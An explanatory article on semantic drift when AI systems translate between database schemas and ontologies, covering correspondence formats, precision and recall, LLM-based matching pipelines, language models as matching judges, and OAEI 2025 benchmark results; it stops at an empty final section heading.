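# Semantic drift when AI systems translate between schemas and ontologies

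## How two schemas describe the same world differently

Semantic drift occurs when translating data between databases or formal vocabularies changes its meaning but the output still looks valid. It is a problem in data integration, the area of computer science that deals with combining records from sources built by different people for different purposes. Two hospitals that pool their patient records need such a translation, as does an online shop that imports product lists from thousands of merchants. Specialists long wrote these translations by hand. In a 2005 article in ACM Queue, the database researcher Alon Halevy estimated that this work took more than half the effort of a typical integration project, and sometimes 80 percent. Large language models, AI systems that interpret and produce text, now do a growing share of it.

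Schemas need translating because people who describe the same thing independently rarely describe it the same way. Halevy used to give students in a university database course a one-page description of an inventory and ask them to design a database for it. Their designs always differed vastly. Designers of real databases start with even less in common, because their organisations want different things from their data.

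### Schemas and ontologies

A database stores facts in tables, and its schema declares which tables exist, what fields each has, what type of value a field takes and which values it permits. A conference organiser's schema might declare a table of papers with a title, which must be text, and a decision, which must be "accept" or "reject". Database software enforces these declarations, so it will refuse a paper whose decision is "maybe". But it cannot detect that two organisers use "accept" differently if their schemas don't record the difference. One might enter it as soon as the reviewers approve a paper, while another waits until the authors have delivered the final version. A program reconciling the two schemas receives only what Halevy's ACM Queue article calls "merely symbols", and the rest of the meaning is in the designers' heads.

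An ontology is a more explicit kind of description, a formal vocabulary of classes, properties and the logical relations between them. A class is a kind of thing, an instance is a particular thing of that kind, and a property links an instance to another instance or to a value. Osman, Pileggi and Ben Yahia (2023), in *Uncertainty in Automated Ontology Matching*, give the example of Italy, an instance of the class Country, and Rome, an instance of the class City. The property capitalOf links Rome to Italy, and another property could link Rome to its population, a number. An ontology also contains axioms, statements from which software can draw conclusions. If one axiom makes City a subclass of Place, software can infer that Rome is a place. Another axiom might make City and Country disjoint, meaning that nothing can be both, and the ontology could not then classify Singapore as both a city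 and a country without contradiction.

Converting tables into ontologies is fairly mechanical. Osman and colleagues used rules to convert tables of statistics about the world's countries. The key field of a table became a class, and the entries in that field became its instances. The remaining fields became properties with values, and links between tables became properties that join two instances. Much of what researchers have learned about matching ontologies therefore applies to database schemas too, and "term" can mean a class, a property or a field in either.

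### Correspondences and alignments

A translation between two such descriptions rests on claims about pairs of terms. The usual name for such a claim is a correspondence, and its standard form has four parts:

$$(e_1,\ e_2,\ r,\ c)$$

Here $e_1$ is a term in the source, $e_2$ is a term in the target, $r$ is the relation between them, and $c$ is a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Ontology Matching with Large Language Models and Prioritized Depth-First Search* (2025) adds an identifier as a fifth part. In its medical example, "clear cell sarcoma of soft tissue" in the NCI Thesaurus, a cancer vocabulary, is equivalent to "clear cell sarcoma" in the Disease Ontology.

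Two terms are equivalent (≡) when they have the same instances. One term is narrower than another (⊑) when all its instances also belong to the other, broader term, which has additional instances. Terms that share only some of their instances overlap, and terms that share none are disjoint. Osman and colleagues explain that the confidence score for an equivalence reflects how similar the matching system found the two terms to be. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine out of ten such correspondences are right.

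An alignment is the whole set of correspondences between two schemas or ontologies. (The word has nothing to do here with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) A matching system normally keeps only the correspondences whose confidence reaches some threshold. To score the result, evaluators compare the system's alignment $A$ with a reference alignment $R$, an answer key that experts have made. Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *OAEI-LLM-T*, give the usual measures:

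$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The expression $|A \cap R|$ is the number of correspondences that appear in both sets. If a system proposes 10 correspondences, 8 of them appear in the key, and the key has 16, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If a system proposed only one correspondence and it was in the same key, precision would be 1 and recall would be 0.06. Their ordinary average would be 0.53, which overstates the performance of a system that missed 15 of the 16 correspondences, while F1 would be 0.12.

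All three measures require an answer key, and experts do not always agree on one. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, by Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, reports on a yearly comparison of matching systems. It lists four reference alignments for the same seven ontologies about conferences: the original, an extended version, a version of the extended one with logical violations repaired, and a crowd-sourced one that gives the share of people who agreed with each correspondence. The same output can have a different precision against each.

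### Where the descriptions diverge

Names are the most visible difference. One purchasing schema in Halevy's article has a field IssueDate where another has OrderIssueDate. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents in industry, describes a platform on which agents could refer to one machining station as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". One name can also cover two things. Qiang and colleagues point out that "chair" in a conference vocabulary matches "chairman" if it means the person presiding but not if it means the furniture.

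Schemas also differ in granularity, or how finely they divide the world. In the country statistics of Osman and colleagues, the first dataset used "Sudan" for the former country, including the south, while the second used "Sudan" for the north alone and had a separate entry for South Sudan. Two established matching tools, LogMap and AML, incorrectly matched the two "Sudan" entries as equivalent. A general rule that the second dataset is finer would not have fixed this, because the second dataset was coarser elsewhere. It had a single entry for the State of Palestine, while the first listed the Gaza Strip and the West Bank separately.

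A simpler difference is in what the schemas cover. One of Halevy's purchasing schemas has an OrderSummary element, and the other has nothing like it. A matching system that must return a match for every term will return a wrong one for OrderSummary.

Two schemas can cover the same facts and still arrange them differently. The difference may be slight, as when designers group a buyer's details under different headings. It is deeper when one designer makes a class out of what another records as a property. *A consensual dataset for complex ontology matching evaluation* (Thiéblin, Cheatham and colleagues, 2020) uses two conference ontologies, ekaw and cmt, that differ in this way. Ekaw has a class Accepted_Paper, but cmt has no such class and represents an accepted paper as a paper with a favourable decision attached.

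Units and time conventions concern the values inside the fields. Thiéblin, Haemmerlé and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards a complex alignment evaluation dataset* that a price in dollars corresponds to a price in euros only through a conversion. Exchange rates move, so the conversion also needs a date. One of the country datasets labelled its columns with ranges of years such as "97-1999", and another had a column for each year. The best-known failure of this kind is the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the root cause was ground software that delivered thruster data in pound-seconds, although the interface documents required newton-seconds and the navigators assumed them. The numbers were of the right type and in the right file, but one pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators'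 models understated each small push by that factor. The errors built up over a nine-month journey, and the orbiter arrived about 170 kilometres lower than planned.

Differences in purpose are the hardest to detect from the schemas themselves. American hospitals report diagnoses using the ICD-10-CM code set, and the rules for assigning codes differ for inpatients and outpatients. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) covers uncertain diagnoses in separate sections for the two groups. When an inpatient's discharge papers give a diagnosis as "probable" or "suspected", the coder has to "code the condition as if it existed or was established", as quoted in RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*. Outpatient and professional billing do not follow that rule. Norwood's *Inpatient vs. outpatient coding differences place provider certainty under the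 spotlight* explains that inpatient codes should reflect the severity of the case and the resources the hospital used, for payment and for statistics. A hospital that spent three days investigating a suspected pneumonia used those resources even if the patient turned out not to have it.

The pneumonia code is therefore sound for billing. A research database of confirmed clinical findings may also have a term "pneumonia", but the two terms will cover different patients. The relation between code and finding also varies by disease, because the guidelines require coders to code only confirmed cases of HIV, Zika and COVID-19.

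Whether a mapping is correct also often depends on what it is for. Halevy observed that a merchant's product often fits several of a retailer's categories, and that the best mapping is the one that leads to more sales. Thiéblin, Cheatham and their co-authors found that experts read "reviewer of a paper" in two ways, as the person who reviews it or as the person assigned to it. They add that a correspondence suitable for passing queries between databases may be unsuitable for logical reasoning over the merged ontologies.

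### What counts as semantic drift

These differences cause semantic drift only when a translation fails to account for them, so that a statement or request means one thing in the source and something else in the target. Ahir (2026), in *IDRAAK*, uses the term in nearly this sense for engineering requirements translated between human languages. In Ahir's example, a device that "shall respond within 50 milliseconds" becomes one that "should respond within 50 microseconds". The new sentence is fluent, but it turns an obligation into a recommendation and cuts the time limit to a thousandth of the original.

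Replacing one word with a broader one can change what a sentence implies. In an example from *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing how reliably language models reason, the premise "My car has four wheels" supports the conclusion "I own a car". If "vehicle" replaces "car" in the premise, the premise is still true of anyone who owns such a car, but the conclusion no longer follows, because a four-wheeled vehicle might be a quad bike. This suggests a workable standard for meaning preservation, which is that the inferences, query answers or actions that matter stay the same after translation.

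In linguistics, "semantic drift" means a change in a word's meaning over time. *Open Horn Type Theory* (2025) recounts how English "nice" came from a Latin word for "ignorant" and passed through "foolish", "reserved" and "fastidious" before it meant "pleasant". *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) cites research that measured such changes in verbs and nouns by comparing texts from different decades. Drift between schemas doesn't require time to pass, because "paper" can have different meanings in two databases at the same time. Time matters only when old and new versions of a vocabulary are in use together. On the industrial platform with the machining station, for example, one agent could work from version 1 of the list of stations while another worked from version 2.

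### Two databases, one conference

The difference between ekaw and cmt is enough to cause drift in an ordinary request. Suppose a conference received 200 papers and two databases record the outcome. The first has a class AcceptedPaper with 50 instances and a class RejectedPaper with 150. The second has a single class, Paper, with 200 instances, each with a decision attached.

Using the first database's terms, an organiser tells an AI system to send the registration form to every author of an accepted paper. The mailing software uses the second database, so the system has to translate the request. Its alignment contains the correspondence (AcceptedPaper, Paper, ≡, 0.9), so it replaces AcceptedPaper with Paper and sends the form to every author of a Paper.

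| | Papers selected | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request as the organiser meant it | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Request after AcceptedPaper becomes Paper | 200 | 50 | 150 |

The output is well formed. The second database declares the class Paper, every paper has authors, and each message goes to a real address with the right title in it. An organiser who checks whether every accepted paper's authors have their forms will find that they do. Scoring the selected papers with the formulas used for alignments gives perfect recall but a precision of 50/200, or 0.25.

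The alignment wrongly records AcceptedPaper and Paper as equivalent, when AcceptedPaper is narrower than Paper, as "car" is narrower than "vehicle". Recording the relation as "narrower" would make the correspondence true, but the translation would still need to include the decision along with the class to select the right papers. Because an equivalence works in both directions, using the same correspondence to load the second database into the first would mark all 200 papers as accepted.

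Whether the mapping does harm depends on the request. If the organiser had wanted to send the conference dates to everyone who submitted a paper, a system that mapped both AcceptedPaper and RejectedPaper to Paper would have reached exactly the right people. Comparing the two counts, 50 and 200, would expose the mistake in the registration request. The alignment's score might not expose it, because nine correct correspondences and one wrong one would still give a precision of 0.9.

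## How a language model matches terms, step by step

Asking a language model about every pair of terms is rarely practical. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which runs the yearly comparison of matching systems, has a task that involves matching 34,418 classes from SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of clinical terms, with 88,955 from the Foundational Model of Anatomy. There are about 3.1 billion possible pairs, but the reference alignment contains only 7,256 correspondences. Most systems therefore work in stages. They turn each term into text, retrieve a few candidates for it, ask the model about those, drop answers that score below a threshold and, in some cases, remove correspondences that contradict one another. Each stage receives only what the previous one passed on, so later stages cannot correct some early mistakes.

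### Turning terms into text

*GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026) first collects the label, synonyms and parents of every class and converts logical axioms into English. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then writes a definition of each class from this material. Definitions help because many classes have little more than a name. On a task that matches OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders, with ORDO, a vocabulary of rare diseases, the judging model ranked the right candidate first 86% of the time with definitions and 62.5% without them. On the SNOMED CT anatomy task, the figure was 82% either way.

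*KROMA* (Nguyen, Barcelos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks information up instead of generating it. The system collects the terms within two links of the one being matched and queries outside knowledge bases for definitions, synonyms and examples. When it matched mouse anatomy to human anatomy with the model Llama-3.3-70B, the retrieved knowledge raised recall from about 76% to 99.5% but lowered precision from 100% to 91%. On a disease task, the retrieved knowledge raised precision from 83% to 98% while recall stayed close to 100%.

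Extra text can also make two different things look alike. Biperiden is a drug for Parkinson's disease, and the benchmark treats its salt, biperiden hydrochloride, as a separate substance. GenOM's definitions described both as drugs that relieve the same symptoms in the same way, and the judging model labeled them equivalent.

Missing text is harder to make up for. The hospital billing code for pneumonia covers suspected cases because of a rule in a separate coding manual. If a system reads only the code's label, synonyms and parents, later stages will have no evidence that the code differs from a confirmed finding of pneumonia.

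### Finding candidates

The next stage takes the text of a source term and returns a short list of target terms. String search finds terms with similar spellings. Embedding search uses a model to convert each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. GenOM computes vectors with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and keeps the ten closest targets for each source term.

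If the right target is not among the ten candidates, the judging model cannot choose it. Song and colleagues found that GenOM's candidates included the right answer for 98.5% of terms when matching the NCI Thesaurus to the Disease Ontology, but for only 90.9% when matching OMIM to ORDO. Even a perfect judging model would miss the other 9%. GenOM later adds pairs found by string-matching tools, which can restore some of the lost answers, but only where the names match.

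Retrieval by similarity is especially poor at finding broader terms. In *AgentMap*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted the equivalents of some source terms from the target ontology, so that the right answer for each of those terms became the deleted class's parent. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the five closest candidates for each term. On a task about drugs, it found 98.1% of the remaining equivalents but 2.6% of the broader terms. Adding the candidates' parents, grandparents and children to the list raised the share of broader terms found to 18.4%. The AgentMap method, which lets the model reject the whole list and then moves up the target hierarchy one level at a time, raised that share to 37.8%.

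Some published scores don't measure retrieval. Nguyen and colleagues tested KROMA on lists of 25 candidates that always included the correct match if there was one. KROMA's F1 of 0.986 on the NCI Thesaurus and the Disease Ontology can't be compared with GenOM's 0.901, because GenOM had to find its candidates among more than 8,000 classes. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues in which a prompting method from the OAEI benchmarks lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished alignment. They attributed the loss partly to the number of candidates and partly to correspondences between broader and narrower terms.

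### The judgement

The model now receives a source term with one or more candidates. GenOM presents a single pair and asks for YES or NO. Before a language model outputs a word it gives every possible word a score, and GenOM uses the scores of these two, $z_{\text{YES}}$ and $z_{\text{NO}}$, to compute a probability:

$$P(\text{YES}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{YES}}}}{e^{z_{\text{YES}}} + e^{z_{\text{NO}}}}$$

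If the score for YES is 2.2 higher than the score for NO, the probability of YES is 0.90. KROMA prompts the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. AgentMap gives the model five candidates and the option of choosing none.

The model's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Song and colleagues asked GenOM's model whether two concepts were equivalent, it often gave almost no YES answers. They had to ask it instead whether both terms referred to the same real-world entity.

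A yes-or-no question about equivalence also has no good answer for a pair like AcceptedPaper and Paper. Answering "yes" produces the faulty correspondence that sent registration forms to rejected authors, but the correct answer, "no", leaves AcceptedPaper without a correspondence unless the system then looks for a broader term. Even experts' conventions can be hard to guess. The benchmark that separates biperiden from its salt lists "quetiapine-containing product" and "quetiapine" as equivalent, though one is a medicine and the other its ingredient. GenOM's model classified them as different, which counted as an error on the benchmark.

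When the model wrongly answers "no", the correct match is usually lost. Later stages may still remove a wrong "yes", though some designs make this harder. AgentMap, for example, accepts a candidate as equivalent if its name or synonym is identical to the source term's, even when the model preferred a broader term. This rule works well in medicine, where two things seldom share a name, but it could treat the two senses of "chair" as equivalent.

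### Thresholds and final selection

A threshold is necessary because most candidates are wrong. On the SNOMED CT anatomy task, taking ten candidates per term gives 344,180 pairs, of which at most 7,256 are correct. A judge that accepted only 2% of the incorrect pairs would add about 6,700 false correspondences, nearly as many as the true ones.

GenOM discards any pair whose probability or cosine similarity is below 0.9. Its developers chose these thresholds on one task and applied them to four others. Tuning them separately for each task would have raised F1 by 0.003 to 0.034. The best threshold also depends on the model. On a task about tumours, lowering the similarity threshold quickly added many false matches to the output of Qwen2.5-7B, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B was much less affected.

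The confidence value attached to a finished correspondence can be hard to interpret. In *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, Qiang, Wang and Taylor explain that their system ranks candidates separately by name, by description and by relations to other terms, then merges the three rankings. A rank has no statistical link to a probability, so Agent-OM reports only that confidence is at least 0.90. OAEI's evaluation software then fills in a value of 1.0, which someone who later opens the file could easily take for certainty.

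Several targets may pass the threshold for the same source term, so a final rule has to choose among them. *Open Ontologies* (2026) tested stable one-to-one matching, which pairs terms so that no source and target would both score higher with each other than with their assigned partners. On the mouse and human anatomy task, this raised F1 from 0.182 to 0.832. Changing the weights given to different kinds of evidence changed F1 by less than 0.004, though the weights might matter more elsewhere, because the anatomy vocabularies offer little structural evidence. On the conference ontologies, the same method reached an F1 of only 0.438.

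A one-to-one rule can discard correct matches when one dataset divides things more finely than the other. The country statistics list the Gaza Strip and the West Bank separately, and both belong to the other dataset's State of Palestine. The rule would keep only one of these matches, even if the model had matched both correctly.

### Logical repair

Some systems check the alignment for contradictions. Suppose it makes both AcceptedPaper and RejectedPaper equivalent to Paper, and the source ontology declares the first two disjoint. Every paper would then have to be both accepted and rejected, so no paper could exist. The matching tool LogMap looks for such conflicts and tends to keep the correspondence with the higher confidence. Here it would remove one wrong correspondence and keep the other. If the alignment contained only the wrong correspondence for AcceptedPaper, the check might find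 no contradiction. Deleting correspondences also cannot recover correct ones that earlier stages missed.

KROMA instead groups two terms only if they are similar and their neighbours in the two hierarchies also match, and it sends unresolved conflicts to an expert. This refinement improved F1 by 1 to 4 percentage points on six tasks. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of false pairs. On the anatomy task, however, precision fell from 92.3% to 90.8% and recall rose from 90.2% to 99.5%, so the whole gain there came from finding more correct pairs.

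### Four designs compared

The designs differ most in how much of the work they give to a language model.

| | Agent-OM | LogMap-LLM | GenOM | KROMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Names, descriptions, relations | Labels, parents, sometimes synonyms | Labels, synonyms, parents, generated definitions | Nearby terms, outside knowledge bases |
| Candidates | Top 3 | Pairs that LogMap finds uncertain | Top 10 | Most similar pairs |
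| Judgement | Merged rankings, then validation in both directions | True or false | Probability of YES | Yes or no, with stated confidence |
| Cut-off | 0.90 similarity | None on the model's answer | 0.9 probability and 0.9 similarity | 8.5 out of 10 |
| Main models | GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4o mini, Llama-3-8B | Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-7B for definitions, Qwen2.5-32B for judging | Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o mini |

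Agent-OM uses agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a database search and act on the results. It gathers all three kinds of context for every term, which is slow and expensive on large ontologies. For the 2025 OAEI comparison, Qiang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o on small tasks and the free Llama-3-8B on the large biomedical ones, so Agent-OM's low biomedical scores are weak evidence about its design. Its developers suggest matching by name first and using the more expensive steps only where the results are poor.

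In LogMap-LLM, LogMap first matches most terms by name, structure and logic, without a language model. The language model then judges only the pairs that LogMap can't settle. On the SNOMED CT anatomy task there were 988 such pairs, compared with the 344,180 that GenOM's top-ten lists would produce.

### Testing the model as a judge

Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) measured how good these judgements are. Their paper, *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, appeared at the computational linguistics conference EACL. In this field, an "oracle" is a person or program that a matching system can consult for a judgement. The researchers tested GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Gemini Flash (1.5, 2.0, 2.0 Lite and 2.5) on nine tasks in anatomy and medicine. The experiments cost less than $50 in total.

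The six prompts differed in whether they used ordinary sentences, whether they gave one or two levels of parent classes, and whether they listed synonyms. A typical prompt placed "alveolus epithelium" in the category "lung epithelium" and "Alveolar_Epithelium" in the category "Epithelium", then asked whether the two terms meant the same thing.

The researchers scored each judge by its sensitivity, the share of right pairs it accepted, and its specificity, the share of wrong pairs it rejected. Youden's index combines them:

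$$\text{Youden's index} = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

A perfect judge scores 1, while one that accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin scores 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using ordinary sentences with synonyms, had the highest average score, 0.55, with a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.73. LogMap's own automatic decisions on the same pairs averaged 0.09, which confirms that these were the cases it could not settle.

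The index varied by task, from 0.82 for OMIM and ORDO down to 0.33 for the Foundational Model of Anatomy and SNOMED CT, where the model rejected more than half of the correct pairs. The published rates imply that the model misjudged about a quarter of the roughly 9,300 pairs across all nine tasks. The choice of prompt could affect the score as much as the choice of model. On the mouse and human anatomy task, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.59 with a prompt that used sentences and synonyms, but 0.08 with a structured prompt.

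Adding the judge improved the finished alignments much less than one might expect from these scores. Average F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.749. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851, but recall fell from 0.691 to 0.683, and F1 fell slightly on two of the nine tasks.

The OMIM and ORDO task shows why the gain was limited. Its reference alignment has 3,721 correspondences, and LogMap alone found 45% of them. LogMap referred only 172 correct pairs to the judge, and would have accepted a third of those anyway. Nearly all the correspondences LogMap missed therefore never reached the judge, so even a perfect judge could have added only about 3 percentage points of recall.

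Lushnei and colleagues also compared the models with simulated judges, which look up the answer key and then give the wrong answer at a fixed rate. LogMap performed about as well with Gemini 2.5 Flash as with a judge that errs 20% of the time, and significantly worse than with one that errs 10% of the time. No human experts took part, so the study does not show how the models compare with specialists.

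A model may have memorised the public answer key to such tests. The researchers checked this on one task by giving the model only the identifiers of the two terms, without names or context. Its index fell to about 0.01, so it had probably not learned the answers by identifier. It could still have read about the terms in training, as a human expert would have.

### What a fallible judge does to an alignment

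OAEI's interactive track uses the same kind of simulated judge to measure how much harm wrong answers do. Two systems, LogMap and ALIN, entered in 2025. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues ran each system ten times at each error rate, and the table gives the average F1.

| Judge | ALIN, conference | LogMap, conference | ALIN, anatomy | LogMap, anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.686 | 0.913 | 0.880 |
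| Never wrong | 0.790 | 0.723 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.887 | 0.881 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.574 | 0.680 | 0.865 | 0.873 |

On the conference ontologies, ALIN gained the most from a perfect judge and lost the most from a poor one. With a 20% error rate, it already did worse than with no judge. On anatomy, where ALIN did well alone, a 10% error rate was enough to make it slightly worse. A perfect judge helped LogMap less than ALIN on the conference ontologies but more on anatomy, and a poor judge hurt it much less on both. In the oracle study, LogMap generally did better with a judge that had a 30% error rate than with none, but here it did slightly worse on both datasets.

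ALIN relies more on the judge's answers than LogMap does, which explains part of the difference on the conference data. With a perfect judge, ALIN sent the judge 554 correspondences and LogMap sent 246. LogMap uses the answers only to filter candidates it already has, whereas ALIN can also add new candidates during the exchange.

The other part is that few of the pairs ALIN asked about were true matches. When ALIN's judge erred 10% of the time, only 56% of its "yes" answers on the conference data were right, compared with 99% of its "no" answers, which implies that about one in eight pairs was a true match. Of 550 such pairs, about 68 would be right and 482 wrong. A judge with a 10% error rate would accept about 61 of the right pairs and 48 of the wrong ones. At a 30% error rate, it would accept about 48 right pairs and 145 wrong ones, so roughly three in four of its approvals would be mistakes.

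The same calculation applies to a language model. About half of the pairs that LogMap sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash were correct matches. At the model's average sensitivity and specificity, about three-quarters of its "yes" answers on those pairs would be correct. If it were equally accurate on ALIN's conference pairs, a smaller share of which are correct matches, only about 30% of its "yes" answers would be correct. A judge's accuracy on one system's doubtful cases is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its "yes" answers in another system.

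Simulated judges are also unrealistic because they make random errors. A model that treats a drug and its salt as the same may do so for many drugs, and repeating the question may not help. In the oracle study, four runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash produced almost identical scores.

### Newer models and combined judges

One response is to combine different matchers. *OntoAligner-Ensemble* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and colleagues, 2026) combines five by voting: one that compares spelling, one that uses the ontology's graph, and three that use language models. The vote covers every pair that at least one matcher proposes, so one matcher can supply a right answer that another failed to retrieve. On eight tasks, mixing different kinds of matcher generally improved precision, while combining only the three language-model matchers more often gave the higher F1.

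Those three used small models (GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). The other results come mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025, and none comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which may well judge better. In the oracle study, models already improved greatly between versions. On the mouse and human anatomy task, Gemini 1.5 Flash rejected 32% of the wrong pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 74%, while the share of right pairs accepted fell only from 99% to 95%.

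A better judge would not necessarily improve the rest of the pipeline. When Song and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini in AgentMap with Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy changed by about two percentage points or less on all four tasks. On the one task where they tried removing the search through the target's hierarchy, accuracy on broader terms fell from 35% to 15%.

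## What the matching benchmarks show

The OAEI has compared matching systems every year since 2004. Its 2025 campaign had 12 tracks, each with its own ontologies and answer keys, and 20 systems took part. Eleven of them entered the anatomy track, while none registered for the track on pharmacogenomics, the study of how genes affect a patient's response to drugs. The best F1 was 0.94 in anatomy but only 0.44 on conference ontologies written in different languages.

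### How the comparison works

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues describe a campaign in three phases. The organisers release the test cases at the end of June, and developers have a month to report errors in them. Developers then run and adjust their systems until the end of September, and may tune them on any public answer key. Finally, the organisers run the software and score its output. If a system needs expensive hardware or a paid model, its developers can submit a finished alignment instead, which the biomedical track accepts on trust.

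The full report on the 2025 campaign came out on 22 December 2025, so the 2026 report has probably not come out yet. OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) lists most of the 2025 tracks and a new one on defence, intelligence and security ontologies.

Making an answer key by hand is slow, so organisers often start from existing work. According to OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026), Martin Ringwald and Terry Hayamizu of the Mouse Genome Informatics database supplied the first version of the anatomy key, and Elena Beisswanger later corrected problems in the data. The biomedical keys come from Mondo and UMLS, two projects that had already linked many medical vocabularies. For data from fan wikis about films and games, the organisers used links that the wikis' editors had placed between pages.

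OAEI's *Results for the Anatomy Task* (2006) proposed another shortcut, for an earlier anatomy dataset. Experts could form the core of a key by checking by hand the 1,400 or so matches that at least four of the five systems had found. Such a key initially lacks the matches that most systems miss, so every system's recall looks better than it is until someone adds them.

### Anatomy: how much identical names explain

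The anatomy track has a single task, matching 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy from the NCI Thesaurus. Matcha, which combines several matching algorithms, had the highest F1, 0.941. This score is less impressive given that a baseline program accepting only pairs with identical names scored 0.766. Curators had harmonised the two vocabularies by hand before the benchmark existed, so a simple comparison of names can find many of the pairs.

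The organisers therefore also report recall+, which is recall on only those correspondences whose two names differ even when ignoring minor formatting. The baseline scores zero on it by design.

| System | F1 | Recall | Recall+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.941 | 0.931 | 0.820 |
| Agent-OM | 0.920 | 0.883 | 0.698 |
| ALIN | 0.912 | 0.884 | 0.700 |
| LogMap-LLM | 0.899 | 0.842 | 0.588 |
| LogMap | 0.881 | 0.848 | 0.602 |
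| Identical names only | 0.766 | 0.622 | 0 |
| LSMatch | 0.761 | 0.634 | 0.037 |

The baseline's recall implies that about 62% of the correspondences in the key have identical names. Matcha missed 7% of all correspondences but 18% of those with different names, and Agent-OM missed 30% of those with different names. LSMatch found almost nothing that the baseline would not have found. Recall+ is the better measure for deciding whether to use a matching system at all, because it excludes pairs with identical names, such as "lung" and "lung", which can be matched without a language model.

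LogMap-LLM has a higher F1 than plain LogMap but a slightly lower recall+. Its language model raised precision from 0.917 to 0.964 by rejecting doubtful pairs, but a few of the rejected pairs were correct.

Progress on this task has been slow. Matcha's F1 was the same in 2024, and Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues see a plateau across the tracks that match classes and properties. One reason they suggest, besides difficulty, is that developers of established systems would rather work on new tracks than improve their scores on old ones.

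### Conferences: smaller ontologies, lower scores

The conference track uses seven ontologies about organising conferences, which make 21 pairs. They are far smaller than the medical vocabularies, yet the scores are much lower. ALIN had the highest F1, 0.65, and 38% of the correspondences it proposed were wrong according to the key. LogMap scored 0.64, Matcha 0.63 and Agent-OM 0.61. A baseline that counts the letter changes needed to turn one name into the other scored 0.56.

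Identical names are less common and less reliable here than in anatomy. The identical-names baseline found 41% of the correspondences in the key. Its precision was 0.76, compared with 0.997 in anatomy, so about a quarter of the pairs with the same name were not matches. Unlike most anatomical terms, ordinary words such as "chair" have several senses.

Part of the difference comes from the answer key used for scoring. The organisers mainly use a version from which they removed logical violations, and LogMap's precision was 0.76 against that version but 0.81 against the original. Two of the seven systems also ignore properties, which lowers their recall.

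### Medicine and the circular economy

The biomedical track has five tasks. The table gives F1 for systems that had no access to example answers. LogMap-Bio is a biomedical variant of LogMap that doesn't use a language model. BERTMap uses BERT, a language model that is older and much smaller than those in current chatbots.

| Task | Agent-OM | LogMap | LogMap-LLM | LogMap-Bio | BERTMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
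| NCI Thesaurus and Disease Ontology | 0.753 | 0.867 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.883 |
| OMIM and ORDO | 0.375 | 0.589 | 0.626 | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| SNOMED CT and Foundational Model of Anatomy | none | 0.651 | 0.682 | 0.680 | 0.790 |
| SNOMED CT and NCI Thesaurus, drugs | 0.446 | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.737 | 0.730 |
| SNOMED CT and NCI Thesaurus, tumours | 0.211 | 0.736 | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.643 |

Agent-OM came second in anatomy, but in this table, where it ran on the small Llama-3-8B, it came last on every task it completed. Adding a language model to LogMap raised F1 on all five tasks, by 0.015 to 0.046. LogMap-Bio, which doesn't use a language model, improved on LogMap by about as much or more on three of those tasks.

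A second version of the track gives systems 30% of the key as training data and scores them on the rest. BioGITOM, a machine-learning system, improved by 0.13 to 0.16 on all five tasks and had the highest score on three. The examples may have helped by showing the key's conventions, such as whether a drug and its salt count as the same substance. BERTMap gained much less, and its score fell on two tasks.

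In the circular economy track, which concerns the reuse of materials and products, systems match a 214-class ontology to one about bio-based products and one about materials. Recall was between 0.82 and 0.91, but no system's precision exceeded 0.5. Half of the 82 correspondences LogMap proposed were wrong. All four systems wrongly matched some terms because the terms' names shared a word.

Confidence scores were little help in finding the mistakes. Every correspondence with Matcha's highest confidence score was wrong. Its published F1 of 0.60 also depends on a confidence cut-off of 0.9, which the organisers chose after looking at the answers. Someone matching two new ontologies couldn't choose a cut-off this way because they would have no answer key. Without the cut-off, Matcha's F1 was 0.255, and 222 of its correspondences were wrong instead of 46.

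### Matching across languages

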